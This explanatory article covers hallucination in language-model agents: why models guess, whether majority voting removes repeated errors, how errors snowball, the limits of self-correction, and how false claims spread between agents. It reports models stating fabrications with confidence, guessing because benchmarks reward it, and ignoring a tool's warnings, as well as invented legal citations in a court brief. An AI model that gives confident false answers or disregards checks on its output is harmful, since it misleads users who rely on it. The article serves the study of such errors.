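# Hallucination in multi-agent systems and whether majority voting removes confident errors

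## What does it mean for a model to be confidently wrong?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Sometimes it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources, and nothing in the wording reveals the problem. Researchers call this a hallucination. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and developers increasingly use the same models as agents that carry out tasks, often over several steps and with tools such as search or code execution. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange their outputs, combine them or vote on them to produce one result.

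One simple remedy for hallucination is to collect several answers to the same question and keep the most common one. This is called majority voting, although with more than two possible answers the winner may have only a plurality. Whether it helps depends on how the voters go wrong, particularly whether they make the same mistakes.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A model does not look its answer up in a table. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Then it adds that token to the text and starts over. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If the scores are $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the probability of token $i$ is

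$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ these become 0.69 and 0.31, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Researchers call always choosing the most likely token greedy decoding. When $T$ is above zero, each answer the model generates is a sample, and samples for the same question can differ.

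In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Models in late 2026 still answer inconsistently, even on easy material. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time, and the best score is 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. The chatbots answered many of them reliably but were clearly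 inconsistent on a handful.

### Three senses of "confident"

People call a model confident for at least three reasons. It may use assured wording, with no "I think" or "possibly". It may state a high percentage when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. Or it may give the same answer in sample after sample. *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025), for instance, measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer.

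A model's wording, its stated probability and its consistency across samples can point to different levels of confidence. Suppose two models are asked what year the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented example, opened. The right answer is 1874. Model A replies "The lighthouse opened in 1871", but it gives that answer a probability of only 55%, and ten samples from it contain seven different years. Model B replies "I'm not sure, but possibly 1871" and gives a probability of 50%, yet nine of its ten samples contain 1871. A user who saw one reply from each would think model A was more confident. Asking again would expose model A's error, but model B would probably repeat 1871.

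A plain majority vote counts only the answers, not how confidently they are worded or what confidence percentage is stated. Confidence can therefore make the vote choose a wrong answer only when it takes the form of repeating that answer, whether by one model or several.

### Scattered, repeated and shared errors

A scattered error is a wrong answer that changes from one sample to the next. A repeated error is the same wrong answer given by one model on most of its samples. A shared error is the same wrong answer given by different models. Here is the lighthouse question again, with ten samples for each kind:

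| Kind of error | Source of the samples | Ten samples (right answer: 1874) | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Model A, ten times | 1874, 1871, 1874, 1902, 1866, 1874, 1859, 1874, 1880, 1891 | 1874, with 4 votes: right |
| Repeated | Model B, ten times | 1871, 1871, 1871, 1871, 1874, 1871, 1871, 1871, 1871, 1871 | 1871, with 9 votes: wrong |
| Shared | Five models, twice each | 1871, 1871; 1871, 1871; 1871, 1871; 1874, 1874; 1871, 1871 | 1871, with 8 votes: wrong |

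Six of model A's ten samples are wrong and the vote still comes out right, because the wrong years split their votes. More samples from model B would only add votes for 1871. Other models might outvote it, provided they don't make the same mistake, and in the last row four out of five do. (An error can of course be both repeated and shared.)

However scattered the wrong answers are, a vote returns the right answer only if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. None of the three birthdays was right, so no vote among them could have helped, although the disagreement is at least a warning sign. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct count is 1, so any vote among those answers returns a wrong number.

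Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined the distinction strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, and they called every other wrong answer inconsistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, tested on trivia and science questions, inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

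As models get larger, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones that voting among a single model's samples can't remove. The models tested date from 2024 and are all much weaker than current ones, so the trend may not continue at the frontier. Tan and colleagues also observed that many self-consistent errors occur in only one model, so voting across different models might remove some of them.

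### Why models guess

The model could have avoided all of this by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, explain why models so often don't, with one part of the explanation for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors it will generate to an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones, and $\hat{p}(x)$ the probability that the model gives to text $x$. Any model then doubles as a classifier: it passes $x$ as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it training text (which the proof takes to be free of error) and half of it false texts picked at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share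 it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of false texts among the model's own outputs satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Every false text that the classifier passes has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so a model that passes many false texts also generates many of them. Every valid text that the classifier rejects has too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other texts. The other rejected valid texts can take no more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ each, so most of it goes to falsehoods. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the texts it passes and the probability those texts have in the training data. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

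Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can classify it well and the bound allows a low error rate. Birthdays are arbitrary, and for facts like these Kalai and colleagues prove a more concrete bound. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be one the sample missed. If one in five birthday facts in the training text occurs only once, about one in five birthday questions will concern someone the text never covered. A pretrained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, less some correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, those corrections come to about one percentage point, plus $\delta$.

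Errors with this origin should vary, because nothing in the text favours one wrong date over another. Other causes favour a single wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mention falsehoods in the training text, such as common misconceptions. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* examines misleading associations, for example between a surname and a nationality, and finds that they produce confident errors that persist in larger models. Because different models learn from much the same text, they are more likely to share errors of this second kind.

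The bound applies to models straight out of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards accurate and helpful answers, and they could in principle also train it to abstain. The second half of the explanation is how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

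OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the paper, illustrates the effect with two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

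Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining costs nothing, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

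In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and made each model abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. Both errors and accuracy fell, so an accuracy leaderboard would rank the more careful version of each model lower. This is good evidence that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring caused the guessing in the first place. Showing that would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules.

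### How often current models hallucinate

Some benchmarks penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. In early December 2026 the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. When these models don't have the right answer, they almost always abstain or answer in part.

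Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, over half of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly. Despite having the highest accuracy, it makes considerably more false statements than the two Gemini models, which can't be wrong on more than about 4 questions in 100, whatever their accuracy.

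Hallucination rates are higher in harder settings. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without it. None of these rates shows whether a model would give the same wrong answer if sampled again.

### Errors about facts the model can state correctly

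The argument about rare facts covers things a model never learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks at a stranger case, in which a model answers a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a slight change to the prompt.

The researchers first kept only questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five further samples. They then put irrelevant text before each question. One version was a child's request for help with a school project. The other, which contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test on which a guess is better than no answer. When the model then answered incorrectly, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy,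 which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. All three are close to defining confidence as how often a model repeats an answer, since an answer with probability 0.9 appears in about nine of ten samples at temperature 1.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the problem worse. About a fifth of the raw Mistral 7B model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

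Among enough errors, some will have high certainty by chance. To test whether chance explains the high-certainty errors, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced them under both the child prompt and the Alice and Bob prompt. For the tuned Mistral model on trivia questions, the overlap (questions in both sets as a share of questions in either) was 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

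The percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because they are shares of errors rather than of all answers, the models are small ones from 2024 (7 to 27 billion parameters), and the Alice and Bob prompt openly invites guessing. But the mechanism still applies to majority voting. Ten samples of one prompt all share its stray wording, so a vote among them can go nine to one for a wrong answer to a question the model gets right when the user asks it plainly.

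## How does a single agent's error reach the user?

An agent is usually a language model inside a loop. A program sends the model a text, called the context, containing the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with reasoning, an answer or a tool call such as a search query. The program runs any tool the model called and adds the reply and the tool's result to the context for the next round. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or runs out of rounds.

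Suppose a user asks such an agent for a leaflet about the lighthouse at Port Ellery, which opened in 1874. In the first round, the model writes that the lighthouse opened in 1871. It then searches for the keeper in 1871, finds a harbour master from that year and names him as the first keeper. It calculates that the lighthouse turns 155 in 2026, and it saves the note "Port Ellery light, opened 1871" for later jobs. The finished leaflet contains three false statements, and a reader could easily take the keeper's name and the anniversary as support for the opening date.

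### Where the error could have stopped

The model could have abstained at the start, but training and scoring both favour guessing. A second sample might have exposed an error that varies between samples, but a single agent normally draws only one. Once the model writes 1871, the date is ordinary text in the context and looks just like one the agent copied from an archive.

A search can still correct the error if it finds the right page, the agent opens it and the model changes its answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these stages separately on hard research questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They collected wrong answers that models had given without any documents, put them back into the conversation as earlier answers, and varied the evidence shown to the model.

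Most models recovered from a confident earlier error when given passages containing the right answer. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss were right about 93% to 95% of the time, within two percentage points of their accuracy without the error. But Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, and to 40% when the user insisted on the wrong answer.

Getting the evidence to the model was harder. In a separate test, two search agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of episodes, even when the researchers put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results. Placing the decisive passage directly in the context raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. Even then, Nemotron searched until its rounds ran out and returned no answer in 19 of 51 episodes. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions, so the figures are rough. In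 the lighthouse example, the search is harder still because the query contains the wrong year and favours pages about 1871.

Some agents receive a clear warning and don't act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents with a tool that checks whether the web links they cite work. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% were dead, because the model kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

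The error can outlast the task because many agents save notes, and a program later puts the relevant ones into the context of a new session. The note about Port Ellery keeps the year but not its source. Storing a source with each note or checking notes before reuse would help, but both add work to every job. Without either, the next session starts with a confident claim and no evidence against it. In a similar test by Pagadala and colleagues, models saw their own earlier wrong answer, confidently worded, and no documents, and 95% of the definite answers they gave repeated it.

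### How one mistake leads to more

The invented first keeper is an example of hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a mistake and then produces further false claims that fit it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used this term in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, for which they wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. The right answer was the same throughout each set, so a model that got it wrong would have to back its answer with a specific falsehood, such as a factorisation of a prime number.

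ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT averaged 40% accuracy and GPT-4 only 17%. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation. When asked in a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When each model was asked about its own false supporting claims in new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

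Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited computation a model can do before each token, which is too little to test whether a large number is prime. A model that starts its answer with "No" has in effect guessed, and it most naturally continues with a reason for "No". Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, which delays the answer, cut errors sharply and eliminated them on the senator questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately.

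The questions were designed to mislead models that answer immediately. Current reasoning models avoid much of this problem by writing out long reasoning first, but they can still make mistakes partway through. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that earlier steps commonly lead reasoning models to misstate facts they get right when asked about them in isolation.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers from small open models. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the one before it was false, and the ratio rose with model size. Part of this may reflect hard topics, where false claims cluster anyway, although Chakrabarti tried to limit that by using only answers that mixed true and false claims. The paper's title overstates the case, since on one benchmark the share of claims with support rose from 37% for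 the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for very large models. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

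That is good evidence that reasoning models are less prone to making new mistakes because of old ones, at least on simple sums. But better reasoning doesn't help when a model works correctly from a false premise. A lighthouse that opened in 1871 would be 155 years old, so a better reasoner given that date would get the same wrong age.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$ and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task is right with probability

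$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is about 37%. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. When accuracy is already high, small gains therefore allow much longer tasks.

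The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent and that a single error ruins the task. It still holds without independence if $p$ is the chance that a step is right when all the earlier ones were. Snowballing doesn't change the chance of success, because it begins after the first error, when the task has already failed. But if accuracy slips evenly from 99% to 98% over the 100 steps, for instance as the context gets longer, the chance of success drops to about 22%.

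The assumption most worth questioning is that nothing corrects a mistake. Suppose a check after every step repairs a share $r$ of the wrong steps but also spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The accuracy per step becomes

$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)\,r$$

| Check after each step ($p = 0.99$) | Accuracy per step | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Repairs half of errors, spoils nothing | 99.5% | 61% |
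| Repairs 90% of errors, spoils nothing | 99.9% | 90% |
| Repairs half of errors, spoils 1% of right steps | 98.5% | 22% |

In the last row the check does more harm than good, because there are 99 right steps it could spoil for every wrong one it could repair. With $r = 0.5$, the check is worth running only if it spoils fewer than about 0.5% of right steps. The calculation also assumes that the agent repairs the error immediately. An agent that discovers the right year only after writing the leaflet must also correct the keeper, the age and the saved note.

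Recent models can complete many easy steps in a row without an uncorrected error. In a single-turn version of the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Real tasks rarely consist of such uniform steps, but it is clearly wrong to claim that all long tasks must fail.

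### Asking the model to review its own work

Asking a model to check its own answer can introduce more errors than it removes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and users don't normally have those answers.

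The trade-off is the same as in the table. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy from a second pass as

$$\Delta = (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_0)\,\mathrm{RecoveryRate} - \mathrm{Acc}_0\,\mathrm{HarmRate}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet it lost 1.1 points overall because about 89% of its first answers were right. Across 29 open models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on those questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

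Newer models are better at correcting their own errors, particularly when they can check an answer against the question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. On average, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only about one point, to 35.4%.

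*AstroAlertBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for one model. On 35 astronomical classification items, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected a significant number of its wrong answers on a second pass and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 made changes in both directions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with as many right answers as before. The sample is too small to settle much, but it is enough to reject the claim that models can't correct themselves.

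Whether a model catches an error probably also depends on where the answer appears to come from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) concerns errors that a model corrects when they come from someone else but misses in its own output. As *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts, fourteen open models missed such errors 64.5% of the time on average, and appending the word "Wait" cut that rate by 89%. So the models could often have found the mistake but didn't. Moving a claim to a fresh session, as Zhang and colleagues did with the false factorisations, is another easy way to help them find it.

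None of this helps much in the lighthouse example, because the request contains nothing to check the year against, and a repeated error would probably reappear in a fresh session.

### What the user can tell from the wording

The user is the last check and usually sees only the final text. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled often.

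How confidently an answer is worded affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". Each experiment had only 25 participants, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confident wording also seems to make readers less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral judgement by a model, with an explanation in hedged, neutral or confident language. Many explanations contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral and 41% with confident. Their stated trust in the system hardly changed with the wording.

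These percentages seem to include explanations with no flaw, where reporting an error is itself a mistake. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of flaw. But moral judgements are an unusual test case, and the effect may be weaker for a date that a reader can look up.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. Users generally overestimated how often the models were right. They judged accuracy better when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probability for its answer.

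That remedy depends on how well the system can tell which of its messages are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), experimenters who knew which of an AI partner's messages were wrong added hedges to only those messages, and people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges were instead placed according to the system's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 landed on correct messages, and the fall in acceptance of wrong messages was no longer statistically significant. A repeated error is especially hard to flag this way because the model's uncertainty about it is low.

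Citations give the user something more concrete to check than an explanation does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This protection depends on the sources being real and on someone opening them.

### Invented cases in a court brief

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in federal court in Los Angeles, neither condition held at first. In a May 2025 sanctions order, Michael Wilner, a retired judge acting as special master (a court-appointed official who handles part of a case), described what happened. A lawyer for the plaintiff used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline a brief, and the outline contained false citations. The lawyer sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who did not know AI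 had helped write it and did not ask. They used the material in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing it.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the decisions, but he couldn't find two of them. When he asked about those, the lawyers filed a corrected version that left out the two cases but still contained other invented material. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and wrote that the false citations had almost ended up in a judicial order.

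## What happens to an error when agents pass work to one another?

Agents in a multi-agent system can pass errors to one another much as the two law firms in *Lacey* did.

Suppose one agent researches the leaflet about the Port Ellery lighthouse, a second writes it and a third reviews it. The research agent finds no page with the opening year, guesses 1871 and passes on the line "Opened: 1871". Its model may have given that year a probability of only 55%, but the line doesn't include the probability or mention the failed searches. The writing agent treats the year as fact and adds that the lighthouse turns 155 in 2026. The reviewing agent checks the leaflet against the research notes and approves it because the two match.

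*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical of systems built with popular frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each agent receives only the text the previous agent wrote, without source documents, confidence scores or any record of where a claim came from. Later agents correct some of the errors they receive, so the paper's claim that every agent trusts its predecessor completely is too strong. A different model may know the right year, and even the same model can sometimes reject its own false claim in a fresh context.

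Passing work on also affects any later vote. If one of three agents wrongly guesses a year and records it as "Opened: 1871", all three may vote for 1871 after reading the note, even if the other two would never have made that error by themselves.

### Chains, hubs and networks

How far an error spreads depends partly on which agents read which messages. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub layout, a coordinator assigns tasks to workers and collects the results, and the workers don't read one another's messages. In a network, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

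In a chain, an error such as a wrong year can reach only the user and the agents that come after the one that made it, so earlier errors can affect more agents. In a hub layout, a worker's mistake reaches the other workers only if the coordinator repeats it, but a mistake by the coordinator can reach all of them at once. In a network, every agent sees the error immediately, including any agent that could correct it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes this trade-off in dense connections, which speed up the exchange of information but also give errors more ways to spread. When several agents repeat an unsupported claim, others may also take the agreement as evidence that it is true.

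### A model of how a false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim between agents much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. A message that explicitly rejects the claim doesn't count. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. The coverage, $S(t)$, is the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents.

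Two numbers drive the model. The passing probability $\beta$ is the chance that one message carrying the claim leads its reader to adopt it. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example after checking it. If $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages agent $i$ reads, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\left[1-\prod_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\right]$$

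The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and now adopts it. The product is the probability that no message passes the claim on.

Suppose an agent hasn't adopted the claim but all three agents it reads have, and $\beta$ is 0.37. Each message fails to pass the claim on with probability 0.63, so all three fail with probability $0.63^3$, or about 25%, and the agent has about a 75% chance of adopting the claim. The chance would be 37% with one such message and about 60% with two.

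The formula treats the three messages as separate chances for the reader to adopt the year. If all three agents copied the year from the same note, their messages contain no more evidence than the note, but under the formula the reader is still twice as likely to adopt the year as after one message. This may well be realistic, since the reader can't tell from the messages that they share a source.

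### When the model predicts growth

While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies. Let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if agent $i$ reads agent $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Each round then multiplies the level of adoption by roughly $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim spreads at first if

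$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the factor by which the number of routes through the layout grows per step, averaged over many steps. In a network of five agents where every message has four readers, the number of routes grows fourfold at each step, so $\rho(A)=4$. With a coordinator and four workers, a message goes out to four workers and then returns to one coordinator, so the number of routes grows fourfold every two steps and $\rho(A)=\sqrt{4}=2$. In a one-way chain of five agents, every route ends after at most four steps, so $\rho(A)=0$.

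Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by running five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each layout. The table gives their estimates and the final coverage, along with the spectral radius calculated from each layout. The third layout is a chain with some random links back to the previous agent, so its spectral radius depends on which of those links it has.

| Layout | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\rho(A)$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Final coverage |
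|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7 | 0 to 1.5 | 82% |
| Network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The one-way chain fails the condition, because 0 is less than 0.005, but the tracked item still reached 92% coverage. These results are consistent because the condition concerns a claim that keeps multiplying as it circulates, and nothing circulates in a one-way chain. In the model, the claim eventually fades from a chain, but at a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, it would take about 138 rounds for the first agent to have a 50% chance of dropping it, and most jobs end long before that.

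For a chain, a more useful measure is the probability that the claim reaches the last agent, which writes what the user reads. If each agent works once and $\beta$ is 0.92, the claim survives four handovers with a probability of $0.92^4$, or about 72%. A developer who used the spectral condition as a safety test would pass every one-way chain, including those that deliver the error to the user most of the time.

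The condition isn't very informative for the other layouts either, because the estimated recovery rates are so close to zero that almost any layout with a loop meets it. Xie and colleagues present the ratio $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$ as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### What the estimates measure

In these runs, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. This makes the measurement unambiguous, but a codeword can't be false, so no agent has a reason to doubt or correct it. The low recovery rates are therefore unsurprising, and we can infer little from them about how often agents would drop a wrong date.

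The model's close fit to the data is also weaker evidence than it looks. For each layout, the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on an average curve. They also started the model with the same level of adoption at every agent, so the fit doesn't show whether the model can predict spread from one particular agent.

$\beta$ also ranges from 0.37 in the network to 0.92 in the chain, so it probably measures more than how readily an agent takes up what it reads. Perhaps an agent with one message to work from copies more of it than an agent with four. Whatever the reason, an estimate from one layout can't safely predict what will happen in another. The model is a good way to think about repeated exposure and loops, but these runs don't show how fast hallucinations spread.

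### False claims in working systems

Xie and colleagues also tested six existing frameworks with three or four agents each: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as hub layouts, and AutoGen and CAMEL as networks. This time the error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but they didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

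In the hub layouts, coverage depended heavily on where the notice started. It reached 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI when the notice started with the coordinator, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which models agents' responses to errors as a matter of degree, likewise concludes that spread depends on the layout, where an error enters, and how the system selects its final output.

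These results still overstate how easily an ordinary hallucination spreads, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's own instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, and an agent has little reason to question a notice about its own data source. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message while the agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The claim rarely reached the final output. The clear exception was MetaGPT on the mathematics problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. (Claims that an attacker had disguised spread far more, but a hallucination has no attacker behind it.)

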